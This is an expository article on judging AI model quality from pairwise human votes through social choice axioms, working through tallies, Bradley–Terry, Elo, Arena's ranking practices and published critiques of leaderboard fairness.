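# Axioms for measuring model quality from pairwise human judgments

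## From pairwise judgments to a ranking of models

A pairwise human judgment is one person's verdict that one AI model answered a request better than another model did. Developers and researchers collect these judgments because much of what people ask of a language model (a letter, a plan, an explanation) has no answer key. An evaluation rule turns the judgments into scores, a ranking, a set of winners, or a lottery over models. Many such rules exist, and two sensible ones can put different models first based on the same judgments.

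Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. It has dealt with the same problem in elections since Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed about voting methods in eighteenth-century Paris. Since Kenneth Arrow's work of 1951, its main tool has been the axiom, a property that a voting rule must have on every possible input. Theorists write down several axioms, each desirable on its own, and prove which of them can hold together. In AI evaluation, the models are the candidates, and the voters are judges, people who compare answers from two models and say which is better.

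### How the judgments arise

The best-known public source of such judgments is Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. On 22 November 2026, Arena listed 427 models on its text chat leaderboard, with scores based on 9,241,799 votes. As Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals both names and draws two new models for the next prompt.

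*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site asks users only to compare models because it is hard to get a large crowd to apply one grading scale consistently. The site supplies no prompts, so that users bring their own questions. A user who cannot decide after one exchange can keep chatting with both models, and can press "tie" or "both are bad" if still unsure. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* treats these as separate outcomes, and they mean different things. But a ranking built from comparisons is relative, so in principle a model could top the list while most of its users press "both are bad".

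According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts only if the user casts it while the models' names are hidden, and one person may vote as often as they like. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes filters that remove votes on heavily repeated prompts (about a tenth of all votes in July 2025), votes on prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity (under 4 per cent), and votes from users whose voting patterns look statistically anomalous.

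Even after filtering, a vote compares two answers to one person's prompt. Two votes on the same pair of models can differ because the people or prompts differ, or because a model answered well once and badly the next time. In the 2025 interface, the winning answer of one round also became context for both models in the next, so successive votes in a session were not independent.

### The tally

A tally is a table that records how many judgments each model won against each other model. The tally below covers three models, with 20 comparisons of each pair.

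| | wins over A | wins over B | wins over C | total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| B | 9 | – | 18 | 27 |
| C | 9 | 2 | – | 11 |

The margin of one model over another is its wins in their head-to-head comparisons minus its losses. A has a margin of 2 over each of B and C, and B has a margin of 16 over C. The tally is balanced, meaning every pair has the same number of comparisons, and it contains no ties. When ties occur, a common convention gives each side half a win.

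Pooling all the judges into one tally loses information. Suppose 20 judges each rank all three models, with eleven ranking them A > B > C, seven B > C > A and two C > B > A. Their tally is the table above. But nine judges with A > B > C, two with A > C > B and nine with B > C > A would produce the same table. Two judges in the first group rank C first, while none in the second group do, and a rule that uses only the tally cannot take that difference into account.

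Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, give a starker case with six models, *a* to *f*. In the first of two populations, 60 per cent of users rank the models in alphabetical order and 40 per cent in reverse. The second consists of ten equal groups with assorted rankings that all place *f* fourth. In both populations, the alphabetically earlier model in any pair wins 60 to 40. If users try only the top three models, *a*, *b* and *c*, 40 per cent of the first population get the three they like least, while everyone in the second finds a personal favourite among them.

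Full rankings from every judge would show which population one is dealing with, but public arenas do not have them. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had 243,329 votes from 90,051 users. That is fewer than three votes per user, while the 50 models made 1,225 possible pairs. For most purposes, only the tally is available.

### What an axiom is

A rule satisfies an axiom only if it meets the axiom's requirement on every possible input. A single tally on which it fails shows that it violates the axiom, but success on any number of tallies doesn't prove that it satisfies the axiom. In machine learning, by contrast, people usually trust a method if it does well on representative data.

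*AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (University of Michigan Engineering, 2025) describes a study that ran several rating systems on two crowdsourced datasets of AI comparisons. The study checked how well the rankings matched win rates in held-out data, how much they depended on settings the user chooses, and whether they followed chains of wins. Under the chain test, if A beats B and B beats C, then A must rank above C. This test is informative as a check on the two datasets, but no ranking rule can satisfy it as an axiom, because an axiom must hold for every possible tally. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 11 to 9, the axiom requires A above C, B above A and C above B, which is impossible in a single ranking.

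A refutation of this kind doesn't show how often a rule breaks the axiom. The violation may not matter in practice if it might occur only on tallies that no real group of judges would produce. But arenas keep adding models, and developers have reasons to look for inputs on which a rule goes wrong, so a guarantee that covers every tally is more useful here than it would be for data that nobody has a stake in.

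### Five rules

The win-rate rule, the simplest of the standard rules, ranks models by their share of wins against each opponent, averaged over all opponents. On a balanced tally, this gives the same order as counting total wins. The rule is also the pairwise form of the Borda count, in which a judge ranks all the models and gives each one a point for every model ranked below it, so each point is a pairwise win.

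Copeland's rule gives a model one point for every opponent it beats by a majority of votes, whatever the margin, and usually half a point for a draw.

Kemeny's rule ranks the models in the order that agrees with the most individual judgments. The number of possible orders grows from six for three models to 3,628,800 for ten, and finding the best one is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known.

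Bradley–Terry starts from an assumption about how votes come about. Each model *i* has a strength s(i), and the chance that it wins a comparison depends only on the difference between its strength and its opponent's:

p(i,j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(i) − s(j)))

Two models of equal strength each have an even chance of winning a comparison, and a lead of 1 gives the stronger model a 73 per cent chance. The analyst then uses maximum likelihood to find the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. These are the Bradley–Terry scores. Adding the same number to every score leaves the predicted chances unchanged, so the analyst can set one model's score to zero.

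Sequential Elo, which Arpad Elo designed for rating chess players, uses the same curve on a different scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, and processes the votes one at a time. If the winner's predicted probability of winning was E before the comparison, the winner gains K × (1 − E) points and the loser loses the same number. The operator chooses the step size K.

The order of the votes affects sequential Elo ratings. Suppose models A and B both start at 1000 with K = 32. If A wins the first vote, A rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. If B then wins the second, it gains about 17.5 points because it had the lower rating, which leaves B at 1001.5 and A at 998.5. If B had won first and A second, A would have finished ahead by the same three points. The tally is one win each in both cases, so sequential Elo is not a function of the tally.

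*Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) points out that an online score such as Elo adapts when the source of the data changes, which can be useful for rating players who improve and decline. For the same reason, the score never converges, whereas a score fitted to all the data at once converges to the true value when there is one. The second situation, with a stable true value, better describes a fixed version of a language model. Chatbot Arena switched from sequential Elo to Bradley–Terry in December 2023. The announcement, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), from LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, cited much more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals as the benefits.

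### One tally, two winners

On the table of A, B and C the four rules that work from a tally split down the middle.

| Rule | What it computes | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | opponents beaten: A 2, B 1, C 0 | A, B, C |
| Kemeny | judgments in agreement: 40 of 60 | A, B, C |
| Win rate | A 55%, B 67.5%, C 27.5% | B, A, C |
| Bradley–Terry | A 0, B +0.36, C −0.80 | B, A, C |

Kemeny's method ranks the models A, B, C because that order agrees with the most judgments, 11 + 11 + 18 = 40. The order B, A, C agrees with 38, since it matches nine judgments on the pair A and B instead of eleven, and the other four orders agree with fewer. A maximal lottery, the probability distribution over models that no other model or mixture beats on average, also puts all its weight on A.

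B ranks first under the win-rate rule because of its results against C. A beats B, but B beats C by 18 to 2 while A beats C by only 11 to 9, and B's seven extra wins outweigh its two-vote loss to A. Copeland's rule ignores the size of a win. Kemeny's rule uses sizes, but the 18 judgments for B over C support every order that places B above C. Both leading orders place B above C, so the comparison between B and C doesn't affect which model comes first.

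The 11 to 9 vote is too close to justify choosing model A, since a fair coin lands heads at least 11 times in 20 about 41 per cent of the time. But chance does not explain why the four rules disagree. If every entry in the table were multiplied by a thousand, A would beat B by 11,000 to 9,000, a margin far too large to be chance, and each rule would still return the same order as before.

The Bradley–Terry model fits this tally poorly. At the fitted scores, B should beat A in 11.8 of 20 comparisons, but it won 9. A should beat C in 13.8, but it won 11. B should beat C in 15.2, but it won 18. B's 18 wins over C imply a wide gap in strength between them, and A's 11 wins over C imply a narrow one. Together these results would put A well below B, but A beat B, so no set of strengths can reproduce all three results. Maximum likelihood still returns the best compromise, and the resulting ranking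 does not show that the fit is poor.

The table also proves by counterexample that neither the win-rate rule nor Bradley–Terry satisfies Condorcet-consistency, the axiom that a model must rank first if it beats every other model head to head by a majority. A does this, but both rules rank it second.

### Why Bradley–Terry and the win-rate rule agree on balanced tallies

These two rules give the same order on every balanced tally for which the Bradley–Terry scores exist, and the proof takes only a few lines.

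Write w(i,j) for the number of times model *i* beat model *j*, and n(i,j) for the number of times the two met. The logarithm of the probability of all the votes is the sum, over all ordered pairs, of w(i,j) × log p(i,j). Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, use this expression, with the same number of votes on every pair, as their description of how Arena ranks models. Raising s(i) slightly increases log p(i,j) at the rate 1 − p(i,j) and decreases log p(j,i) at the rate p(i,j). The slope of the whole sum with respect to s(i) is therefore

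Σ over j of [ w(i,j) × (1 − p(i,j)) − w(j,i) × p(i,j) ] = Σ over j of [ w(i,j) − n(i,j) × p(i,j) ].

At the maximum this slope is zero for every model. If W(i) stands for the total wins of model *i*, then

W(i) = Σ over j of n(i,j) × p(i,j),

or in words, observed wins equal expected wins. The fitted scores above pass this test. The expected wins for A are 8.2 against B and 13.8 against C, which makes 22, and 22 is what A won. The fit can miss on each pair separately, as it does here, but it cannot miss on a model's total.

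Now let the tally be balanced, with N comparisons of every pair. Define f(x) as the sum of 1 / (1 + e^−(x − s(j))) over all the models *j* on the list. When x is the strength of model *i*, this sum includes a comparison of *i* with itself, which contributes exactly one half. The condition on wins then becomes

W(i) / N + 1/2 = f(s(i)).

The function f is the same for every model and strictly increasing in x, so ranking models by strength gives the same order as ranking them by wins, and models with equal strengths have equal wins. The same argument holds when a tie counts as half a win for each side.

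The scores exist, and are unique up to a shared constant, as long as each group has at least half a win against the other however the models are split into two groups. If one model won all its comparisons, its fitted strength would grow without bound, while its win rate would be 100 per cent.

On a balanced tally, Bradley–Terry thus adds a scale and predicted win chances but ranks the models in the same order as the win-rate rule. If a counterexample that uses only balanced tallies shows that one of these rules violates an axiom about rankings, the other rule violates it too. When some pairs have been compared more often than others, the sum on the right-hand side differs from model to model, so the argument fails and the two rules can produce different rankings.

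### How Arena ranks models now

Arena still fits a Bradley–Terry model. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announces the release of its open-source code, describes the current version. It weights votes to offset unequal numbers of comparisons. A "style control" extension estimates the effect of an answer's style separately, so that presentation is not mistaken for quality. Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard.

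In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats, which it converts into comparisons. It found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the earlier turns of the chat, so it added a term to the fit for each bias. With terms like these, a model's observed wins still equal its expected wins, but the expected wins depend on the circumstances of each comparison as well as on the models' strengths. Arena's ranking can therefore differ slightly from the ranking by win rate even when the votes are balanced.

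Ties also affect the results. Arena offers a version of its text leaderboard that excludes them, which cuts the top model's votes by about 23 per cent, from 4,273 to 3,309. The top three models keep their places, but one Anthropic model rises from eleventh to ninth. Scores also spread out, as one would expect if the fit counts a tie as half a win for each model, which pulls their estimated strengths together.

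According to Arena's *Ranking Method*, the rank column gives every model its own rank, by order of score. On 22 November 2026, for example, Gemini 4 Neon and Muse Wonder held ranks 3 and 4, although both showed 1,512 points. Recent papers disagree about whether Arena shows ties. Hays and colleagues state that it does not allow them, which is correct at least for the rank column, while Haghtalab and colleagues state that it displays ties when confidence intervals overlap.

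Arena now reports the uncertainty in a separate "rank spread" beside the rank. The best rank in a model's spread is 1 plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. On the text board of 18 November, Arena gave the fourth-placed model 1507 ± 6 points, an interval from 1501 to 1513. Two models had intervals entirely above 1513, so its best rank was 3. Nine other models, including those two, had intervals that reached above 1501, so its worst rank was 10.

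The formula for the best rank in a model's spread is the one Chiang and colleagues gave in 2024 for the displayed rank itself. Under that older display, the first three models in the 18 November ranking would have held rank 1, and the next five would have shared rank 3. The display changed in the second half of 2025. In July, Arena still told users to expect more ties in the rankings, and by 21 December LMArena's *Text Arena* had a column for the spread.

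Arena also says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. Unlike ties in a ranking, these ties do not always carry over from one pair to the next. On 18 November the first model had a spread of 1 to 3, the third of 1 to 8 and the ninth of 4 to 20, so the first was tied with the third and the third with the ninth, but the first was not tied with the ninth. An axiom about rankings needs an order in which ties always carry over, and on Arena only the order by score meets that condition.

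## Equal treatment of judges and of models (anonymity and neutrality)

An evaluation rule is anonymous if its result does not depend on which judge gave which judgment. It is neutral if renaming the models changes only the names in the result. The win-rate rule, Copeland's rule, Kemeny's rule and Bradley–Terry satisfy both axioms, as long as they report ties as ties, because they start from a tally without judges' names and apply one formula to every model. Sequential Elo violates anonymity. A leaderboard can also violate either axiom through choices made outside its rule, for example when its operator decides whose votes to count or which models to show more often.

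Each judgment is a record (k, i, j), meaning that judge *k* preferred model *i* to model *j*. A rule is anonymous if reshuffling the judges' names among the records never changes the result. A rule is neutral if, for any renaming σ of the models, replacing every record (k, i, j) with (k, σ(i), σ(j)) gives model σ(i) the place that model *i* had before.

Neither axiom implies the other. A rule that copies one chosen judge's ranking is neutral but not anonymous. The win-rate rule with ties broken alphabetically is anonymous but not neutral.

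Together the axioms force some ties. Suppose 20 judges vote once each and split 10 to 10 between A and B. Swapping the two models' names produces the same records with the two camps of judges exchanged. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same, neutrality requires it to reverse, and only a tie does both. Similarly, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 11 to 9, then renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the tally unchanged, so a neutral rule that works from the tally must tie all three. A leaderboard that insists on a separate rank for every model therefore has to favour someone on such tallies, or draw lots. (The two axioms are also premises of May's theorem on majority rule, which the next section covers.)

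### Equal votes or equal people

In an election each voter casts one ballot, so a rule that treats ballots equally also treats voters equally. On Arena people can vote as often as they like, so counting every vote equally can give some judges more weight than others. Suppose one judge votes 500 times for A over B, and three others vote once each for B. The pooled tally is 500 to 3 for A, and the first judge has 500 times the weight of each of the others. If each vote is instead weighted by one divided by the number of votes its judge cast, B wins 3 to 1.

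The second method treats judges alike, in that two judges could exchange their entire voting records without changing the result. But if they exchanged single votes, the result could change, so the method violates anonymity as defined above. No rule can both ignore who cast each vote and give every judge the same weight.

Arena's rule ignores who cast each vote. The basic example that LMArena published with its ranking code reads only three columns of data: the first model, the second model and the winner. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, study a log of 1,795,852 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, cast under 491,867 judge identifiers, or 3.7 votes each on average. In the part of the log that they studied most closely, the most active 1 per cent of identifiers cast 22 per cent of the votes, roughly 60 each, against two or three for the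 rest. An identifier stands for a network address, so colleagues in one office may share an identifier, and a person who votes from home and from work may have two.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the leaderboard is supposed to measure. Someone who submits 60 different requests provides 60 pieces of evidence about how models handle requests, but they all reflect one person's taste. Arena's filter against anomalous voters limits the influence of some individuals, but it depends on a judge's whole record, so it cannot be anonymous at the level of single votes.

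### Sequential Elo and the order of votes

Sequential Elo violates anonymity because a judge's place in the voting order affects how much their vote counts. The effect is much larger in the 11 to 9 vote between A and B than in the previous section's two-vote example. Suppose 20 judges vote once each, both models start at 1000 and K = 32.

| Order of the votes | Final result |
|---|---|
| A's 11 wins, then B's 9 | B leads by 101 points |
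| B's 9 wins, then A's 11 | A leads by 156 points |
| Any order, with one Bradley–Terry fit to all 20 | A leads by 35 points |

In the first row, the model with fewer wins finishes well ahead. The step size K stays the same however many votes have come in, so early votes gradually lose influence as later ones arrive. These two orders are the extremes, and a smaller K would reduce the effect of vote order.

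Operators can shuffle the votes many times and combine the results. Averaging over every possible order would restore anonymity, because each judge would appear in each position equally often. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) tried shuffling in *Ranking Unraveled*, the University of Michigan study behind the chain test described earlier, using 2,858 comparisons of 11 models. With K = 25, two runs of 10,000 random orders each still ranked Llama 2 7B Chat and StableLM Zephyr 3B differently, with scores ranging from 1425 to 1440. Chance should move the average of the final ratings over 10,000 orders by only about half a point, so the difference between runs may come from the way the study combined the orders.

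Daynauth and colleagues advise against using Elo to rank language models. Yet when they fitted each system to three quarters of 244,978 Arena comparisons and predicted the rest, Elo had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.90, compared with 0.82 for Bradley–Terry. A rule can therefore violate anonymity and still predict well. The objection to Elo on a public leaderboard is that two models' places may depend on who voted last.

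### Weighting judges by demographic group

*HUMAINE*, a leaderboard from the research-recruitment company Prolific, deliberately departs from anonymity. Prolific defined 22 groups by age, ethnicity and political affiliation in the United States and the United Kingdom, and sought about 1,000 people for each. Participants held two conversations each, 41,934 in all, and gave 21,352 sets of judgments on 27 models. Nearly everyone therefore judged about once, which removes the problem of voters who judge many times.

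The statistical fit gives each AI model a baseline strength, plus adjustments for the judge's age group, ethnic group and political group. Prolific computes the final score by averaging over these groups, weighting each by its share of the census population. The ranking could change if an older and a younger participant exchanged votes, which violates anonymity. Two participants with the same age group, ethnicity, politics and country could still exchange votes without changing the ranking.

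The argument for weighting votes is that visitors to an open site choose themselves, so they may not represent the public. Suppose a group makes up 30 per cent of the public but only 10 per cent of the judges. Counting all votes equally gives its members a third of the influence they would have if everyone voted. To treat all members of the public equally, an analyst has to weight the votes, counting each vote from this group 3 times and every other vote 0.78 times. Prolific found that age groups disagreed more than ethnic or political groups did, so the age of the judges can affect the result.

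Weighting also makes the result less precise. In the example, it loses as much precision as discarding 31 per cent of equally weighted votes would. Weighting also corrects only for the groups someone has chosen. A panel could match the census on age, ethnicity and politics and still contain too many people who enjoy trying out AI. The census describes residents, while a developer may care more about its product's users.

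In this study, weighting had little effect on which model came first. Prolific, which has a commercial interest in recruited panels, reports that group differences were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 97 per cent of Prolific's statistical simulations. Weighting sets only a group's share in an average, so it does not guarantee that a model the minority likes will rank near the top. A later section discusses this separate problem.

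### Whether old votes should count as much as new ones

A leaderboard that pools several years of votes treats judges from 2023 and judges from today alike, which makes sense only if their votes mean the same thing. Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,260,967 Arena votes about pairs of models that had not changed, such as dated versions and models with published weights. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 per cent and, for the same pair, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

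The judges seem to have become harder to please. Among identifiers active for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month, and newcomers who arrived later cast harsher first votes. The rise persisted after controlling for the prompt's language, subject and difficulty, and for changes to the site. But the log contains no prompt text, so harder requests could still explain part of the rise.

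Judges' preference for the stronger model showed no trend in 2024. That model won 66.5 per cent of decisive votes, meaning votes for one answer or the other, and the 95 per cent interval for the change in this share over the 7.4 months ran from −1.9 to +1.9 points. The share was less steady in 2023, when there were few votes. The 2024 data give no reason to discount older votes under a rule that uses only decisive votes.

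Many rules also count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side, as Chen and colleagues do in their own ratings. Under these rules, rising standards affect scores. Suppose the stronger model always wins 66.5 per cent of decisive votes, but decisive votes fall from 70 to 56 per cent of all votes, roughly the drop the study found in 2024. The model's overall score falls from 61.6 to 59.2 per cent, and its Elo lead shrinks from about 82 points to 65, although neither model has changed. Pooling votes from the two periods therefore mixes a wider rating scale with a narrower one.

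Discounting votes by age would give early judges less influence, as sequential Elo does. For a more targeted correction to the "both are bad" share, Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models on the site and measuring the drift on them. When they estimated the drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average rise for 18 models fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. They add that if users' needs really have grown, a measure of current satisfaction should reflect that.

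### Neutral rules and neutral processes

Bradley–Terry is neutral because the probability it assigns to the votes depends on the models' strengths and vote counts, not their names. If two models swap names, the counts and fitted strengths listed under those names swap too. But a neutral fit doesn't guarantee that people are neutral when they choose which models to enter, how often to show them, and which scores to publish.

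One can test the whole process for neutrality by imagining that two developers secretly exchange models, so that each model gives the same answers as before but under the other company's name. If the process is neutral, each model's expected rank stays the same. A process that shows every model equally often passes this test. One that shows high-scoring models more often also passes, even though it treats models unequally, because any model with the same score would get the same treatment. A process that shows a model more often because of who developed it fails the test.

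Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Arena's process in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To identify models being tested, they also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

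Singh and colleagues' best-known finding is that a developer could privately test several unreleased variants under code names, see the scores, and release only the best one. They counted 27 variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Every measured score includes some luck, so the best of several scores tends to be too high. To demonstrate this, they entered the same Cohere model twice. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

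The intervals around the scores of the identical copies were about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the difference between them. But a developer who can choose among copies benefits from chance, because with intervals that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues also simulated variants of differing quality, and put the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants in one passage and 100 points for 10 in another. The gain depends on how much the variants are assumed to differ.

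The study also found large differences in how often models appeared. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34 per cent of comparisons, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3 per cent. If a site picked pairs at random from 60 models, each would take part in about 3.3 per cent of comparisons. The sample averaged only about 65 comparisons a day, so chance inflates the daily maximums. In the overall totals, which are more reliable, Google's models received an estimated 19.2 per cent of the data and OpenAI's 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent.

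Developers whose models appear more often also get more user prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with none, 30 per cent or 70 per cent of the training examples drawn from Arena. On a test set of 500 Arena prompts, scored by an AI judge, their win rates against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent respectively. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve.

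Arena also stopped showing some models. Singh and colleagues found 205 of the 243 models effectively retired, although Arena's code listed only 47. The retirement rate was 80 per cent for proprietary models and between 87 and 89 per cent for open ones. Retirement can affect rankings because the prompts change over time. In a simulation with four models, B usually beat D on the kind of task that was most common early on and usually lost to D on the kind that was most common later. When D was retired halfway through, B's early wins still counted but B didn't face D on the later tasks, and B and C ranked higher than they did when D stayed.

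### Arena's reply and later changes

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It states that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, that larger laboratories enter more models because they build more, and that Arena deliberately shows the best models more often "regardless of provider". If this account is accurate, the policies pass the exchange test above. But Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers knew they could test many variants at once, in which case the policies could still fail in practice.

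LMArena estimates that private testing raises a score by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks as new votes arrive. Even 11 points can matter near the top, where scores are close together. New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not any advantage from choosing the variant that Arena's users like best. LMArena regards letting developers choose a variant this way as a useful service.

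LMArena also objected that Singh and colleagues put open models' share of the data at 8.8 per cent, when the correct figure was 40.9 per cent. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the study's figure for open-weight models brings it to about 39 per cent, so the two sides nearly agree on the total. LMArena's objection to the training experiment is stronger, since the experiment used a fixed test set and an AI judge instead of votes on the live site.

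The software developer Simon Willison thought Arena's first public responses avoided the central issue, that companies could withdraw low scores without anyone seeing them. This is still possible under *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the Arena policy in force in October 2026.

| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena shares private results only with the developer |
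| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, within Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena lists possible reasons for retirement but sets no shares |
| Favour pairs whose results are still uncertain | Sampling is "typically uniform", with adjustments |
| Publish a complete list of retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

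The list of retired models dates from June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. LMArena also promised there to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, which would let outsiders check for unequal treatment. In the 2026 policy, it promises only "a fraction of the data". Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release.

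Arena also states that reweighting the votes keeps its scores unbiased however often it shows each model. In the original Arena design, as Haghtalab and colleagues describe it, each vote is weighted by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair, so a vote on a pair drawn ten times as often counts a tenth as much. This corrects for unequal sampling, but a model with a tenth of the votes still has a confidence interval about three times as wide. Reweighting also cannot correct for a developer's choice of which variant to release, or supply a retired model's results on newer kinds of prompt.

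Arena sometimes makes decisions about individual models too. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog entry gives no reason, so outsiders cannot tell whether Arena would have done the same for another company's model.

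## Respecting unanimity and responding to new judgments (Pareto efficiency and monotonicity)

Anonymity and neutrality do not ensure that a vote for a model counts in its favour. A rule that ranked models by their losses, with the most-beaten model on top, would satisfy both. Pareto efficiency and monotonicity exclude such a rule. Pareto efficiency requires that if every judge prefers model A to model B, the rule must not rank B above A. Monotonicity requires that an extra judgment in a model's favour never lowers that model's rank.

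Bradley–Terry satisfies both axioms on a leaderboard, where each model has its own score. But it can violate Pareto efficiency when it must compute scores from the features of an answer, as in the reward models used to train language models.

### Unanimity in a tally

A tally doesn't show whether every judge preferred A to B. One could instead require that A rank no lower than B if A beat B at least once and B never beat A, but Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) show in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that this is too strong. In their example, A beat B 100 times, B beat C once and C beat A once. The requirement puts A no lower than B, B no lower than C and C no lower than A, so all three models must tie despite A's 100 wins over B. Bradley–Terry puts A 4.7 points above B, with C halfway between them, so its ranking contradicts both of the single votes.

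Their workable definition also uses the results against everyone else. A must not rank below B if

- A beat B more often than B beat A, and
- against every other model, A has more wins and fewer losses than B has.

In the first section's table of three models, the axiom applies to A and C. A beat C by 11 to 9, and A had 11 wins and 9 losses against B, while C had 2 wins and 18 losses against B. So A must not rank below C, and all the rules in that section satisfy this condition. The axiom doesn't constrain the order of A and B, because B did better than A against C.

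If every judge leans towards A over B, and the judges compare all pairs equally often, a large enough tally will very probably meet the definition's conditions. If some pairs are compared more often than others, it may not. For example, if B has met some third model ten times as often as A has, B will usually have more wins against that model, even if every judge prefers A. The axiom will therefore often not apply on an arena where older models have far more votes than new ones.

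### Why maximum-likelihood scores respect unanimity

The proof works by swapping two strengths. Suppose A and B meet the conditions, but the fit gives B the higher strength. Swapping their strengths and leaving the rest unchanged does not affect the probability of votes between other models. Against any third model, A has more wins than B, and after the swap A also has the higher probability of winning.

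For example, suppose A has 11 such wins and B has 2, and the log probability of a win is −0.5 for the stronger model and −1 for the weaker. Before the exchange, these wins contribute 11 × (−1) + 2 × (−0.5) = −12 to the total. Afterwards, they contribute 11 × (−0.5) + 2 × (−1) = −7.5. The contributions from the losses and from the votes between A and B increase in the same way. The exchanged strengths make the votes more probable, so the original strengths cannot have been the maximum-likelihood fit.

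The argument relies only on the chance of a win rising strictly with the lead in strength. It therefore also holds for the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses the normal curve instead of Bradley–Terry's logistic curve.

The proof does not assume that the fitted model generated the votes, which matters because analysts often pool votes from people for whom the model is false. Noothigattu and colleagues mention a study in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The researchers fitted one Bradley–Terry model to all the answers and used the ranking to help a kidney exchange set priorities. The model describes a single person who perceives the patients' merits imprecisely. The workers may instead have disagreed about what counts as merit, but the Pareto guarantee holds either way.

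### Monotonicity

Noothigattu and colleagues prove a stronger property than plain monotonicity. If A gains wins over B and nothing else in the tally changes, A's score must not fall relative to any other model's, and B's must not rise relative to any other model's.

In the first section's table, the Bradley–Terry scores were 0 for A, +0.36 for B and −0.80 for C. Adding five wins for A over B makes A's and B's scores equal. A's lead over C grows from 0.80 to 0.97 and B's shrinks from 1.16 to 0.97, even though none of the new votes involve C.

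The theorem holds when the fits before and after the change are unique and the curve that turns a lead in strength into a chance of winning is strictly increasing, differentiable and log-concave. Log-concave means that each further unit of lead adds no more to the logarithm of the chance than the unit before it. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller curves have all three properties.

The idea of the proof is short for three models. Fix A's strength at zero, and let b and c be the strengths of B and C.

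1. Extra wins for A over B cannot raise b. The old fit was the best one for the old votes, so a new fit with a higher b would do no better on those. It would also make the extra votes less probable than the old fit does, so it could not be the best fit to the new tally.
2. Once b is fixed, the best value of c does not depend on the number of votes between A and B, because c has no effect on their probability.
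3. The best value of c rises and falls with b. For Bradley–Terry this follows from the rule that observed wins equal expected wins. If b falls, C's expected wins over B go up, and c must fall to bring the total back to the number C actually won.

So b and c each fall or stay the same, and A doesn't lose ground to B or C. Fixing B's strength at zero instead shows, by the same reasoning, that B doesn't gain ground on A or C. The proof for any number of models is much longer because many strengths can change at once. In one of the four-model examples that Noothigattu and colleagues plot, adding votes between two models reverses the order of the other two.

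They also describe monotonicity as an incentive to take part, since a judge knows that an answer can move the scores of the two models being compared only in the intended direction. But the answer can still change how those two compare with other models in ways the judge doesn't want. In the example above, a judge who likes C best and prefers A to B would push A further ahead of C by answering honestly.

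The other tally-based rules are also monotonic. Under the win-rate rule, an extra win for A over B raises A's share against B, lowers B's share against A and changes no other share. Under Copeland's rule, it can only add to A's points and subtract from B's. If Kemeny's ranking already places A above B, that ranking still agrees with the most judgments after the extra win. Monotonicity therefore gives little reason to choose one of these rules over another. The best-known methods that violate monotonicity are elimination methods such as instant-runoff voting, where extra support for a candidate can make that candidate lose by changing who is eliminated early.

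### May's theorem

For two models, May (1952) proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* that simple majority rule is the only rule that returns a result on every input and is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive. Each judge prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent, and the result is a win for A, a win for B or a tie. Positive responsiveness is a slightly stricter form of monotonicity. It requires that if A is winning or tied, and one judge moves in A's favour while the others stay as they were, A wins outright, and likewise for B.

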